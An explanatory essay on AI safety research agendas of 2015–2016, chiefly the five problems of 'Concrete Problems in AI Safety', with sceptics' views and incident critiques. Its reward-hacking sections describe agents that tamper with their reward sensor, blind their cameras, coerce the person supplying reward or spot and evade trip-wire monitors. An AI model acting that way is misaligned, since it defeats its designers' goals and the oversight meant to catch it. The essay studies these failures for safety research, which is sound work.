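# AI Safety Research Agendas of 2015 and 2016: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Its Contemporaries

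## AI safety research in 2015 and how to judge which agenda caught on

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm their makers did not intend. Between December 2014 and August 2016, four groups each set out a research agenda with a list of open problems. They were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, with students and colleagues; and six machine-learning researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *Concrete Problems* is often credited with bringing safety into mainstream machine learning. Whether it did, and how, depends partly on what the field looked like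 beforehand and partly on what it means for an agenda to catch on.

### How a learning system is trained

Most software consists of explicit instructions. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a general-purpose program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that adjusts them until the program does well on some score. This score is called the objective function, and training maximises or minimises it. In supervised learning, the programmer supplies examples labelled with the right answers. When the program is given a photograph and outputs "dog", the objective function measures how far this output is from the correct label, and the procedure adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough adjustments, the program can label photographs that were not among the examples.

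Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the right answers. The system, usually called an agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, along the way. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, so the objective function is the total reward over a run. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky gives the example of the Atari player built by DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns. It chose controller inputs, received the game score as its reward, and learned to play many of the games very well.

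Training responds only to the objective function, not to whatever else the designer had in mind. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the danger with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the designer awards 1 point for delivery and deducts 0.01 for every step to discourage delay. Going straight through takes 10 steps and scores 0.90, while going around the vase takes 12 and scores 0.88. Because the score doesn't include the vase, training favours the route that breaks it, and more thorough training makes that outcome more certain. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list every hazard in advance.

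The reward signal is another weak point. Karnofsky points out that an agent that could act outside a video game might earn the maximum reward by altering the sensor that reports its reward and then preventing anyone from changing it back. This would formally solve the problem its designers set. The agent might find this solution only once it became capable enough, so it could look safe in testing but fail in use.

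### Who worked on safety before 2015

Two organisations did almost all of the work called AI safety in 2014, and together they spent $1.75 million on it, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. One was MIRI, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future in general. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy reviewed the field in 2015 and noted that MIRI's research involved more mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than most machine learning did. Its review also lists some newcomers, among them the Future of Life Institute, a centre at Cambridge and a planned hundred-year study at Stanford, none of which was a machine-learning laboratory.

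There was more safety research if one includes work that did not carry the label. Amodei and colleagues describe a large existing machine learning literature on robustness, sensitivity to risk and how an agent can explore without doing damage. They also cite a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni urged their colleagues to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm people. AI Impacts counted only organisations with explicit safety programmes, so its figure excludes work of this kind.

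Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the long-term concern in the most detail. As Open Philanthropy summarises the argument, machines may come to match people at most intellectual work and then surpass them by a wide margin, perhaps very quickly. This could produce an extremely powerful agent whose goals do not match human interests. Since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, even a harmless-sounding one could lead such an agent to take the resources that people need to live. In Bostrom's best-known example, a factory system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible ends up converting the Earth into paperclips. The system does this by pursuing exactly the goal it has, which is the same problem as in the vase example, on a far larger scale.

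The book reached people well outside philosophy. Elon Musk recommended it, and in 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. Over 300 applicants together asked for nearly $100 million. AI Impacts estimates that spending on AI safety roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and reached perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had programmes.

### Why many machine-learning researchers held back

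Hardly anyone disputed that a badly stated objective can produce bad behaviour. In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, and Eric Horvitz, a former president, gave the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible and finds it driving at 125 miles an hour. They wrote that many stories about runaway superintelligence are variations on this theme. They wanted scholars to study loss of control even if the risk was very small and remote, but urged their colleagues to concentrate on nearer problems, such as software bugs, cyberattacks and the handover of control between people and machines. They thought a runaway "intelligence explosion" ran counter to what computer scientists know about the limits of learning and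 reasoning.

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was blunter. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In an earlier version of the remark, which appears in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was too far away to know how to work on it productively. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still agree that it was too early for productive research.

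Ng's view also fitted the technology that was making money at the time. Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that almost all the economic value of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) came from supervised learning. A supervised program that labels photographs takes no actions, and Amodei and colleagues agree that a system which only outputs recommendations has relatively little scope for harm. But reinforcement learning, which trains programs to take actions, was advancing fast. DeepMind published its Atari results in *Nature* in 2015 and its Go-playing program in the same journal in early 2016. The evening before Ng's talk in San Francisco, that program won its first game against the champion Lee Sedol. Amodei and colleagues list the rise of reinforcement learning, more complex environments and more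 autonomous systems as reasons to study accidents more.

Other objections were technical. Critics of *Superintelligence* pointed out that an image classifier's objective function has little in common with the "final goal" of Bostrom's imagined agents, and that forecasting errors accumulate too quickly for anyone to plan around a technology thirty years away. Open Philanthropy looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks but found most of what it read unconvincing. It agreed with Russell that many critics were attacking a different scenario, in which conscious machines come to resent people.

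The dispute most relevant to the agendas is whether early work could be useful. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had long suspected that advanced AI would be so different from current systems that present research would be irrelevant to it. He changed his mind partly because conversations about open technical problems persuaded him that there was plenty worth doing, whenever advanced AI arrived. In early 2016 his organisation asked to talk to 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and spoke to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, and Karnofsky thought that the field gave them little incentive to. The sample probably understates scepticism, since a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk. Still, it suggests that a new agenda had to overcome more indifference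 than hostility.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that talk of extreme scenarios can become "unnecessarily speculative", and cited two of the sceptics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, in support. Instead of trying to refute the sceptics, they proposed to discuss accidents in terms of practical problems with modern methods.

### The documents in order

- 23 December 2014: MIRI released "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, with an announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014). MIRI later changed the title to begin with "Agent foundations", hence the short name "agent foundations agenda".
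- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on AI. The document attached to it, by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, is the "priorities article".
- 4 May 2016: MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team, which meant three people, would turn to problems in machine learning.
- June 2016: *Concrete Problems* appeared. It already cites "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, the central technical paper of Russell's programme.
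- 27 July 2016: MIRI published its machine-learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which MIRI's *New paper* (2016) compares with both its older agenda and *Concrete Problems*.
- 29 August 2016: Open Philanthropy's grant of $5,555,550 over five years launched a centre at Berkeley under Russell, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016). Its focus was value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want, as Conn (2016) explained in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

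MIRI's turn towards machine learning was therefore public before *Concrete Problems* came out, and cannot have been a reaction to its success.

### What counts as catching on

"Traction" here means take-up by machine-learning researchers and laboratories. Four things can measure it.

The simplest measure is laboratory authorship, or whether employees of the leading AI laboratories write papers on an agenda's problems. It shows commitment by the people who build the systems, but it favours any agenda whose authors already worked at those laboratories.

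Funded research and staff show whether anyone pays people to work on the problems full time. In August 2016, Russell's programme did much better by this measure than by citations, since the Berkeley grant came to about $1.1 million a year when the whole field was spending perhaps $6.6 million. But funding can't always be credited to one agenda. For example, Paul Christiano, who wrote *Concrete Problems* with five others, had support from a Future of Life Institute grant.

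Citation counts are hard to interpret because a paper can cite work without adopting its agenda. Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom's book as an example of the extreme scenarios they prefer to leave aside, and they cite MIRI's papers while observing that MIRI had not focused much on modern machine learning. Neither citation is evidence that they had adopted the cited programme.

The last measure is whose names for the problems researchers use. An agenda can do well on this measure through its wording alone. In July 2016, MIRI published a chart that gives "domesticity" as another name for its own "impact measures", and "avoiding negative side effects" from *Concrete Problems* as a rough match. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had written about the same problem in 2012, calling it "reduced impact". If later papers use the phrase "side effects", it has spread from *Concrete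 Problems*, but the idea may have come from elsewhere.

These measures can favor different agendas. An agenda might attract grants but few citations, or its terms might become standard in the field while laboratories work on something else.

### Six candidate explanations

Several explanations could account for the success of *Concrete Problems*, and more than one may be true. They are testable because they predict somewhat different patterns of adoption.

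1. Content ready for experiment. Amodei and colleagues chose problems "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for each. If that was decisive, the problems that were easiest to test should have drawn the most work.
2. Authors inside laboratories. Four of the six worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, where they could start projects and recruit colleagues. Follow-up research should then have come disproportionately from those two places, especially at first.
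3. Timing. The paper came out three months after the Go match, when reinforcement learning had everyone's attention. This could explain an advantage over the documents of the winter of 2014–15. It cannot by itself explain an advantage over MIRI's machine-learning agenda, which followed about a month later and covered many of the same problems.
4. Money. Spending on the field doubled twice in two years, and new grant-holders needed something to work on. If funding did most of the work, research should have grown where the grants went, whichever agenda described the problem.
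5. Groundwork by the other agendas. Bostrom's book, the open letter and MIRI's papers may have made safety discussable, leaving the 2016 paper to collect the credit. Its references and acknowledgements should show the debt.
6. Breadth. Two of the five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift (a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use), already had a sizeable literature. Researchers in those areas could cite the paper and describe their existing work as safety research, in which case citations would climb without much change in what anyone studied.

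## The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

An accident, as Amodei and colleagues define it, is unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real AI system. A designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely stated, and the finished system produces harmful results that the designer did not expect. The authors sort accidents by where the design went wrong:

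- The designer wrote down the wrong objective function. Harm would follow even if the system learned perfectly from unlimited data. Negative side effects and reward hacking belong here.
- The designer has the right objective, or at least a way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, but cannot afford to evaluate it often. The system has to extrapolate from a few evaluations and may do so badly. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
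- The objective is right, and a system with accurate beliefs would behave well, but this one has too little data, badly chosen data or too simple a model. It may do harm while it is still learning (safe exploration) or when conditions change (distributional shift).

The paper's running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which can fail in all five ways. It might knock over a vase to save time, switch off its camera so that it sees no mess, throw out somebody's phone with the sweet wrappers, push a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop, or apply habits learned in the office on a factory floor where they are dangerous. Distinguishing the problems is useful because they need different solutions. More training data may help with the factory floor but not with the vase.

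### Negative side effects

The robot breaks the vase because its objective function leaves the vase out. Amodei and colleagues wanted a general solution, rather than leaving each designer to patch such omissions separately, because side effects are similar even across very different jobs. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, since people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them.

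The most direct remedy for side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an impact regularizer, which is a penalty for changing the environment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot earns 10 points if a box is on the far side of the room at the end of a run, and loses 1 point for the time it takes to go around a vase. Going straight through earns 10 points and going around earns 9, so the robot goes straight through and breaks the vase. The designer then adds a penalty of 3 points for every object that differs between the start and end of the run. Going straight through changes both the box and the vase and now earns 4 points, while going around changes only the box and earns 6, so the robot goes around.

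| What the robot does | Task score | Objects changed | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight, breaks the vase | 10 | box, vase | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Goes around the vase | 9 | box | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Stays where it is | 0 | none | 0 |

The robot now goes around, although the objective function has no term specific to vases. Moving the box also counts as a change, but the 3-point penalty is the same on either route and smaller than the reward. If the penalty is below 1 point per object, the robot still scores higher by breaking the vase. Above 9, moving the box at all loses points, so the robot does nothing.

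Penalising changes from the starting state also gives the robot a reason to stop other people from changing things. Suppose a colleague is about to carry a chair out. If the robot lets this happen, both the box and the chair will have changed by the end, and it scores 9 − 6 = 3. If it spends another point's worth of time blocking the doorway, the chair stays and it scores 8 − 3 = 5. Amodei and colleagues predicted that an agent under such a penalty would resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other agents. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, produced this behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a goal square, and could do so just as quickly without touching the food, but under the starting-state penalty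 it took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

A better baseline is the room as it would have been under a passive policy, with the robot standing still. The colleague removes the chair in that case too, so the missing chair no longer counts as a change. Leaving the colleague alone now scores 9 − 3 = 6. Blocking the door scores 8 − 6 = 2, because both the box and the chair differ from the baseline.

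But the passive comparison can also go wrong. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the conveyor belt, where it will break unless the agent takes it off, and reward the agent as soon as it does. In the passive version the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With the numbers above, rescuing the vase and stopping earns 10 − 3 = 7. Rescuing it, collecting the reward and then losing 1 point to put it back on the belt earns 10 − 1 = 9. In their experiments, the agent put the vase back whenever the penalty counted the rescue as a change.

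Standing still can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. The 2016 paper suggests comparing instead with a mediocre policy known to be safe. Lindner and colleagues reply that writing such a policy for tasks like driving takes expert knowledge and a lot of time, and is sometimes not feasible.

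Later researchers fixed some of these problems. Krakovna and colleagues compare the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is then penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this also removes the incentive to tidy up. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. The robot receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it.

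Measuring the size of a change is a separate difficulty. Depending on how the designer describes the room, Amodei and colleagues point out, a spinning fan is either constant or constantly changing. Krakovna and colleagues measure how much of the world the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(comparison, s) − R(present, s), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, the sum runs over every state s, and R(x, s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, three vases, each either intact or broken, have 8 possible arrangements, all reachable at the start. Breaking one vase leaves 4 reachable, for a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5, and breaking all three leaves 1, for a penalty of 7/8. A cruder measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the comparison state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so after one vase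 is broken, breaking the other two adds no penalty.

In small grid worlds, combining this measure with the skip-one-action comparison prevented the bad behaviour that Krakovna and colleagues tested for. Lindner and colleagues still consider the choice of comparison an open problem. They add that in a chaotic environment, where any action changes many things, a penalty may either stop the agent from acting or be too weak to matter. Not every change is bad, so someone also has to decide which ones are.

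According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly used tests to look for harmful actions by agents built on language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports that with a side-effect penalty, the share of these agents' risky favours that harmed an absent team fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours they granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

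Amodei and colleagues also suggested that a designer could train the penalty itself over many tasks, so that what a painting robot learns about furniture carries over to a cleaning robot. Or the designer could discourage the agent from getting into a position to do damage, for example by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is the amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry into its future state. It measures how precisely the agent can control its environment, which is a poor guide to harm. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or not. Conversely, if somebody writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum even if it can hurt nobody. Penalising empowerment might also lead an agent to smash a vase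 to remove the option of smashing it later.

Avoiding side effects is a proxy for not harming other people's interests, since there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore also discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine helps a person towards goals that only the person knows, but it describes systems with a rich enough model of people to do this in general as a long way off. An agent could instead be uncertain about its own reward and start from the assumption that random changes are probably bad, though this also needs a baseline from which to measure changes.

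"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes an experiment in a toy room with a block to move and many vases in the way. The layout changes in every episode so that the agent cannot memorise it. The experiment tests whether a penalised agent learns to avoid obstacles that its task reward does not cover. The next steps would be to test the penalty in real environments, and then on entirely new tasks.

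### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the agent scores well on its objective function in a way that defeats the function's purpose, whereas side effects are damage that the function leaves out. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. Training cannot distinguish such a strategy from the intended one, because both earn a high score. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. An evolutionary search for a timekeeping circuit once produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

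Amodei and colleagues argue that these failures have general causes, which make the right objective hard to write for even a careful designer. Often the designer can only reward what the sensors report, and a robot's camera shows only part of the office. Sometimes the designer picks a measure that normally correlates with success, but the correlation fails once a system optimizes the measure strongly, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but if its reward depends on bleach use, it can pour the bottle down the drain. An objective can also reinforce itself. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, the larger type attracts more clicks, and a short burst of interest can make an advertisement permanently dominant.

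Reward hacking can also result from how the agent and its reward are built. A more complicated agent has more bugs that training can lead it to exploit. A reward that depends on an abstract idea, such as whether a room looks tidy, may need a neural network to judge it, and that network may score some odd inputs far too highly. An agent may also tamper with the device that computes its reward, as in Karnofsky's example of the altered sensor, which is usually called wireheading. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes wireheading as especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce that person.

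Several of the proposed remedies change the reward. A designer could combine several measures of the same goal, though one bad strategy might fool all of them. Capping the reward discourages strategies that have a small chance of an enormous reward, but does not stop the robot from shutting its eyes. Training the reward function on examples beforehand and then freezing it keeps the agent from influencing it, but also rules out later corrections. A more ambitious idea is to make the reward function itself an agent that looks for situations the learning system rates highly but a person would rate low. This agent must be more powerful than the system it checks, in a sense the paper calls "somewhat subtle".

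The remaining proposals limit the agent's ability to interfere with its reward. If the agent plans ahead using a model of the world, the designer can score its plans before it acts and penalise any that involve rewriting the reward function. Scoring them afterwards would be too late, since the rewritten function would give full marks. The designer might also train the agent so that it has no information about how its reward is produced, or isolate the reward using ordinary security engineering. Another option is to set trip wires, which are weaknesses the designer introduces deliberately and monitors, so that an agent exploiting one can be detected and stopped. A very capable agent might recognise the trap and do something less obvious. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says a full solution seems very difficult.

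Most earlier work on reward hacking was theoretical, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes experiments that would induce it. The proposal starts from the "delusion box" of Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, which lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to receive high reward. Researchers can attach a delusion box to any reinforcement learning environment, but an environment where the chance to cheat arises naturally would be better, such as a physics simulation so detailed that an agent could alter the light that reaches it. A good learning method would keep pursuing the external goal instead of cheating.

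### Scalable oversight

The true measure of an office robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do this for every training run, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible or whether the user looks pleased. These signals can lead to both problems above, because a glance would miss a broken vase or dirt under the rug that a careful inspection would notice.

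Amodei and colleagues recast this as a learning problem that they call semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but its score depends on all of them. If it runs 1,000 episodes, sees the reward in 100 and ignores the other 900, it learns about as slowly as if it had run only 100. The aim is to use those 900 to learn almost as fast as if it had seen all 1,000 rewards. The agent may see the reward in random episodes, or it may choose when to ask for it, a version that Amodei and colleagues found more interesting.

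The most direct method is to train a second model that predicts the reward from what the agent can observe, and to give its predictions less weight where they are uncertain. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide to what a full inspection would find, and later that visible dirt is a guide that is even easier to check. It also has to learn when these guides fail. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that occasional access to the true reward would discourage deception, because hiding a mess under the rug makes the user's reaction a worse guide to that reward, and the agent depends on having good guides.

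"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers two alternatives. In the first, people give the system rough facts about its output as a whole instead of judging single cases. For example, they might tell a language system that the average sentence contains at least one noun. It was unclear how to extend this to agents, whose actions affect the data they see next. In the second, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, delegates the details to sub-agents, and rewards them for completing their parts. The top-level agent could then manage with very little feedback. A footnote adds that sub-agents might fail to serve the top-level agent's real goals, much as the top-level agent might fail to serve people's.

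The experiment is the easiest of the five to set up. A researcher takes a standard control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, shows the agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes, and checks whether it still learns nearly as well. The next step is Atari games, where the agent might have to infer the scoring by asking a few well-chosen questions about frames in which enemy ships blow up. Amodei and colleagues add that a good method would be useful for reinforcement learning even apart from safety. A researcher could therefore take up the problem without accepting any argument about risk, which matters for the paper's reception.

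### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it does not know. The worst outcome in an Atari game is losing, but a robot helicopter can crash into the ground. Common exploration methods ignore this difference. Some occasionally choose an action at random, and others assume that an untried action is good until it proves otherwise. Newer methods stick to one exploratory plan for a while, which could do more damage than random movements because the agent carries a bad plan further. Yet it often takes very little knowledge to see which option is safer. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy a book about them instead of a tiger.

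Engineers usually hard-code a response to the danger, for example by programming a helicopter to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know what they are. Neither condition is likely to hold for an agent that runs a power grid.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and takes most of the remedies from existing work. One approach changes what training maximises. In an invented example, a cautious strategy earns 5 points every time, while a risky one earns 10 in 99 runs out of 100 and loses 300 in the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so it favours the risky strategy, which averages 6.9. A method that maximises the worst-case score favours the cautious one. In 2016 nobody had tested such methods with deep neural networks.

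An expert's demonstrations can give the agent a sensible starting policy, so it needs to explore less. Simulators let it make mistakes without doing harm, but no simulator captures everything, and some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary. An agent can also explore freely wherever recovery is certain. A quadcopter high in the air has time to recover from almost any error, and may even dive, provided that a trusted policy could still pull it out. Asking a person about each risky action raises the problem of scalable oversight again, because there may be too many actions for anyone to judge, or they may happen too fast. The agent would also have to recognise which of its actions are risky, and find something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

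"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes an experiment using a suite of toy environments with many physical and abstract hazards. The hazards need to be regular enough for a clever agent to predict, but too varied for it to just memorise. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already offered something similar, but each has its own particular catastrophes, and an agent might learn to avoid only those.

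### Distributional shift

Machine-learning systems often perform badly on inputs unlike their training data, yet remain confident in their answers. Some of the paper's authors had seen this in speech recognition, where a system trained on clean recordings makes many mistakes on noisy ones but reports high confidence. The office robot might meet a pet for the first time and try to wash it with soap. Such errors are dangerous because of the confidence that accompanies them. If a program is sure enough of a wrong medical diagnosis, it won't ask a doctor to check it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore calls for systems that usually perform well in new conditions and can tell when they are performing badly.

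Developers have plenty of labelled data from training but little or none from the place of use. Suppose a speech system gets 2% of words wrong on clean recordings and 30% on noisy ones, and that 10% of its training recordings are noisy. Its average error on the training recordings is 4.8%, but in a café where half the recordings are noisy it would be 16%. A developer who knows how noisy the café is can work this out from the training recordings by giving each noisy one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each clean one a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. In general, the weight of an input x is p\*(x)/p₀(x), its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training.

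This method, importance weighting, assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both settings. Amodei and colleagues call this a very strong assumption and point out that nobody can test it without labels from the new setting, so the method might fail without warning. It also becomes unreliable as the two settings become less alike. If only one training recording in 10,000 were noisy, each noisy one would count 5,000 times, and the estimate would depend on a handful of examples.

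Another option is a model flexible enough to be right in both settings, but the real world is often more complicated than the model. Econometricians have methods for cases where they can specify only part of the model. Linear regression, for instance, finds the right coefficients even if the mix of inputs later changes, as long as the noise averages zero for every input. Some machine-learning researchers had gone further and modelled only a system's errors, to estimate from unlabelled data how often it was wrong. This can work even when the system performs very badly in the new setting, since the estimate then only has to be large. But it needs its own assumptions, such as that certain errors are independent. The simple engineering approach is to train on many kinds of data. One of the paper's authors had found that this helped in speech recognition, though developers would still need to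 detect conditions unlike any in the training data.

Once a system detects unfamiliar conditions, it has to decide how to respond. It could ask a person, but it may not know what to ask or may not have time. An agent could also gather more information, by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear or by trying a dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled setting. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" identifies hardly any existing work on this.

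"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes training a leading speech system on a standard dataset and then testing it on noisy and accented speech. The system's confidence should be calibrated on this speech, even if its transcriptions are poor, so that about 80% of the words it reports with 80% confidence are right. It should also lose no accuracy on the original data. According to the paper, such a system would have obvious practical value.

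### Superintelligence and the neighbouring agendas

None of the five problems requires a superintelligent machine. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately leaves superintelligence out because it treats discussion of such extreme scenarios as too speculative and imprecise. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) likewise called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

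Davis (2014), one of the two sceptics Amodei and colleagues cite on this point, objects in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and that important parts of Bostrom's argument weaken without this idealisation. But Davis also believed that understanding human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI, and that engineers could very easily fit a robot with an off switch it cannot block. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, treat a correct objective as hard to write even for a cleaning robot, and describe shutting down an unwilling agent as an interesting problem in its own right. Their view of how hard it is to specify what people want is closer to Bostrom's than their citations suggest.

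"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not rule out large accidents. It described their risk as harder to gauge than that of small ones, and predicted that the same basic problems would become more important as systems took on more of society's work. It argued that research on present systems would probably be useful against many different risks, near and distant. Researchers who disagreed about superintelligence could therefore run the same experiments.

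"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has a brief section on related efforts, which lists MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community". The paper acknowledges that MIRI had studied some of the same topics, including wireheading and counterfactual reasoning, but "at a more philosophical level". It lists the 2015 open letter and the priorities article under other calls for work on safety, and notes that the article covers several further topics and deals with accidents more briefly. The same group includes informal essays by Steinhardt and Christiano, two of the paper's authors, which inspired parts of the paper. Russell's work on value alignment has no separate entry and appears in the paper mainly as one possible approach to side effects.

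"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is more favorable toward engineers who work on software that controls physical equipment, and it praises a formal proof of safety for the US aircraft collision avoidance system. It adds that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. It ends the list with privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems that also deserve research. A machine-learning researcher who read this section would have seen the paper as part of their own field and MIRI as outside it.

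### Accidents that start in the organisation

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe object to the paper's definition of an accident. If an accident is a departure from what the designer intended, people looking for its cause will examine the designer and the system, but may overlook the company that deployed it. Raji and Dobbe reviewed incidents involving real AI systems and found that the paper's vocabulary covers a range of the faults, but that a fuller explanation has to include the people and institutions around the software.

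One case is the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board summarises the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was driving itself at 45 miles an hour. Its system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

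In the paper's terms, this might be a failure to handle unfamiliar inputs, or a human check that came too late. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It found that inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and the lack of an adequate safeguard against their complacency had contributed, and it traced all of these to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe call the safety culture the official cause, which slightly overstates the finding. But the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, took much the same view, describing the failures of both the operator and the driving system as "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

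A crash in Florida on 7 May 2016, the month before the paper came out, shows another difficulty with judging accidents by intent. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was turning across its path, killing the car's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. Tesla had warned drivers not to use the system this way, so what happened went against the company's stated intentions. But the system's design allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods, which the NTSB listed as a contributing factor.

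Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, cite Raji and Dobbe and take the objection further. Drawing on research into disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, they argue that accidents can happen when every component works as specified, because safety depends on how the components, including people, interact. On this view, better components are necessary but never enough. One of their examples is a program that allocated extra care to patients in the United States, using the cost of past treatment to measure how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, the program underestimated their needs. Amodei and colleagues would recognise this as a badly chosen objective and could recommend a better one. Kroll and colleagues ask how developers who were explicitly worried about bias could have missed the problem, which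 is a question about how an organisation perceives risk.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes "a few" technical problems in machine learning and does not offer a complete theory of accidents. It supports research on fairness and policy, and warns that good methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each system. The problems it describes can also arise in a well-run company. Even an attentive operator would be safer in a car that could detect when its perception was unreliable, and the paper notes that there may be no time to ask a human for help.

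The reply is incomplete, however. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that people often use "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk, but its list of related problems omits how companies staff, test and supervise their systems. The policy questions it mentions concern the economic and social consequences of machine learning. A laboratory that treated the five problems as all of safety would have had no reason to look for what the NTSB found at Uber. This narrow scope may also have made the paper easier to adopt, since researchers can run an experiment with vases in a simulated room without asking their employer to change anything.

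## The Future of Life Institute's open letter and research priorities

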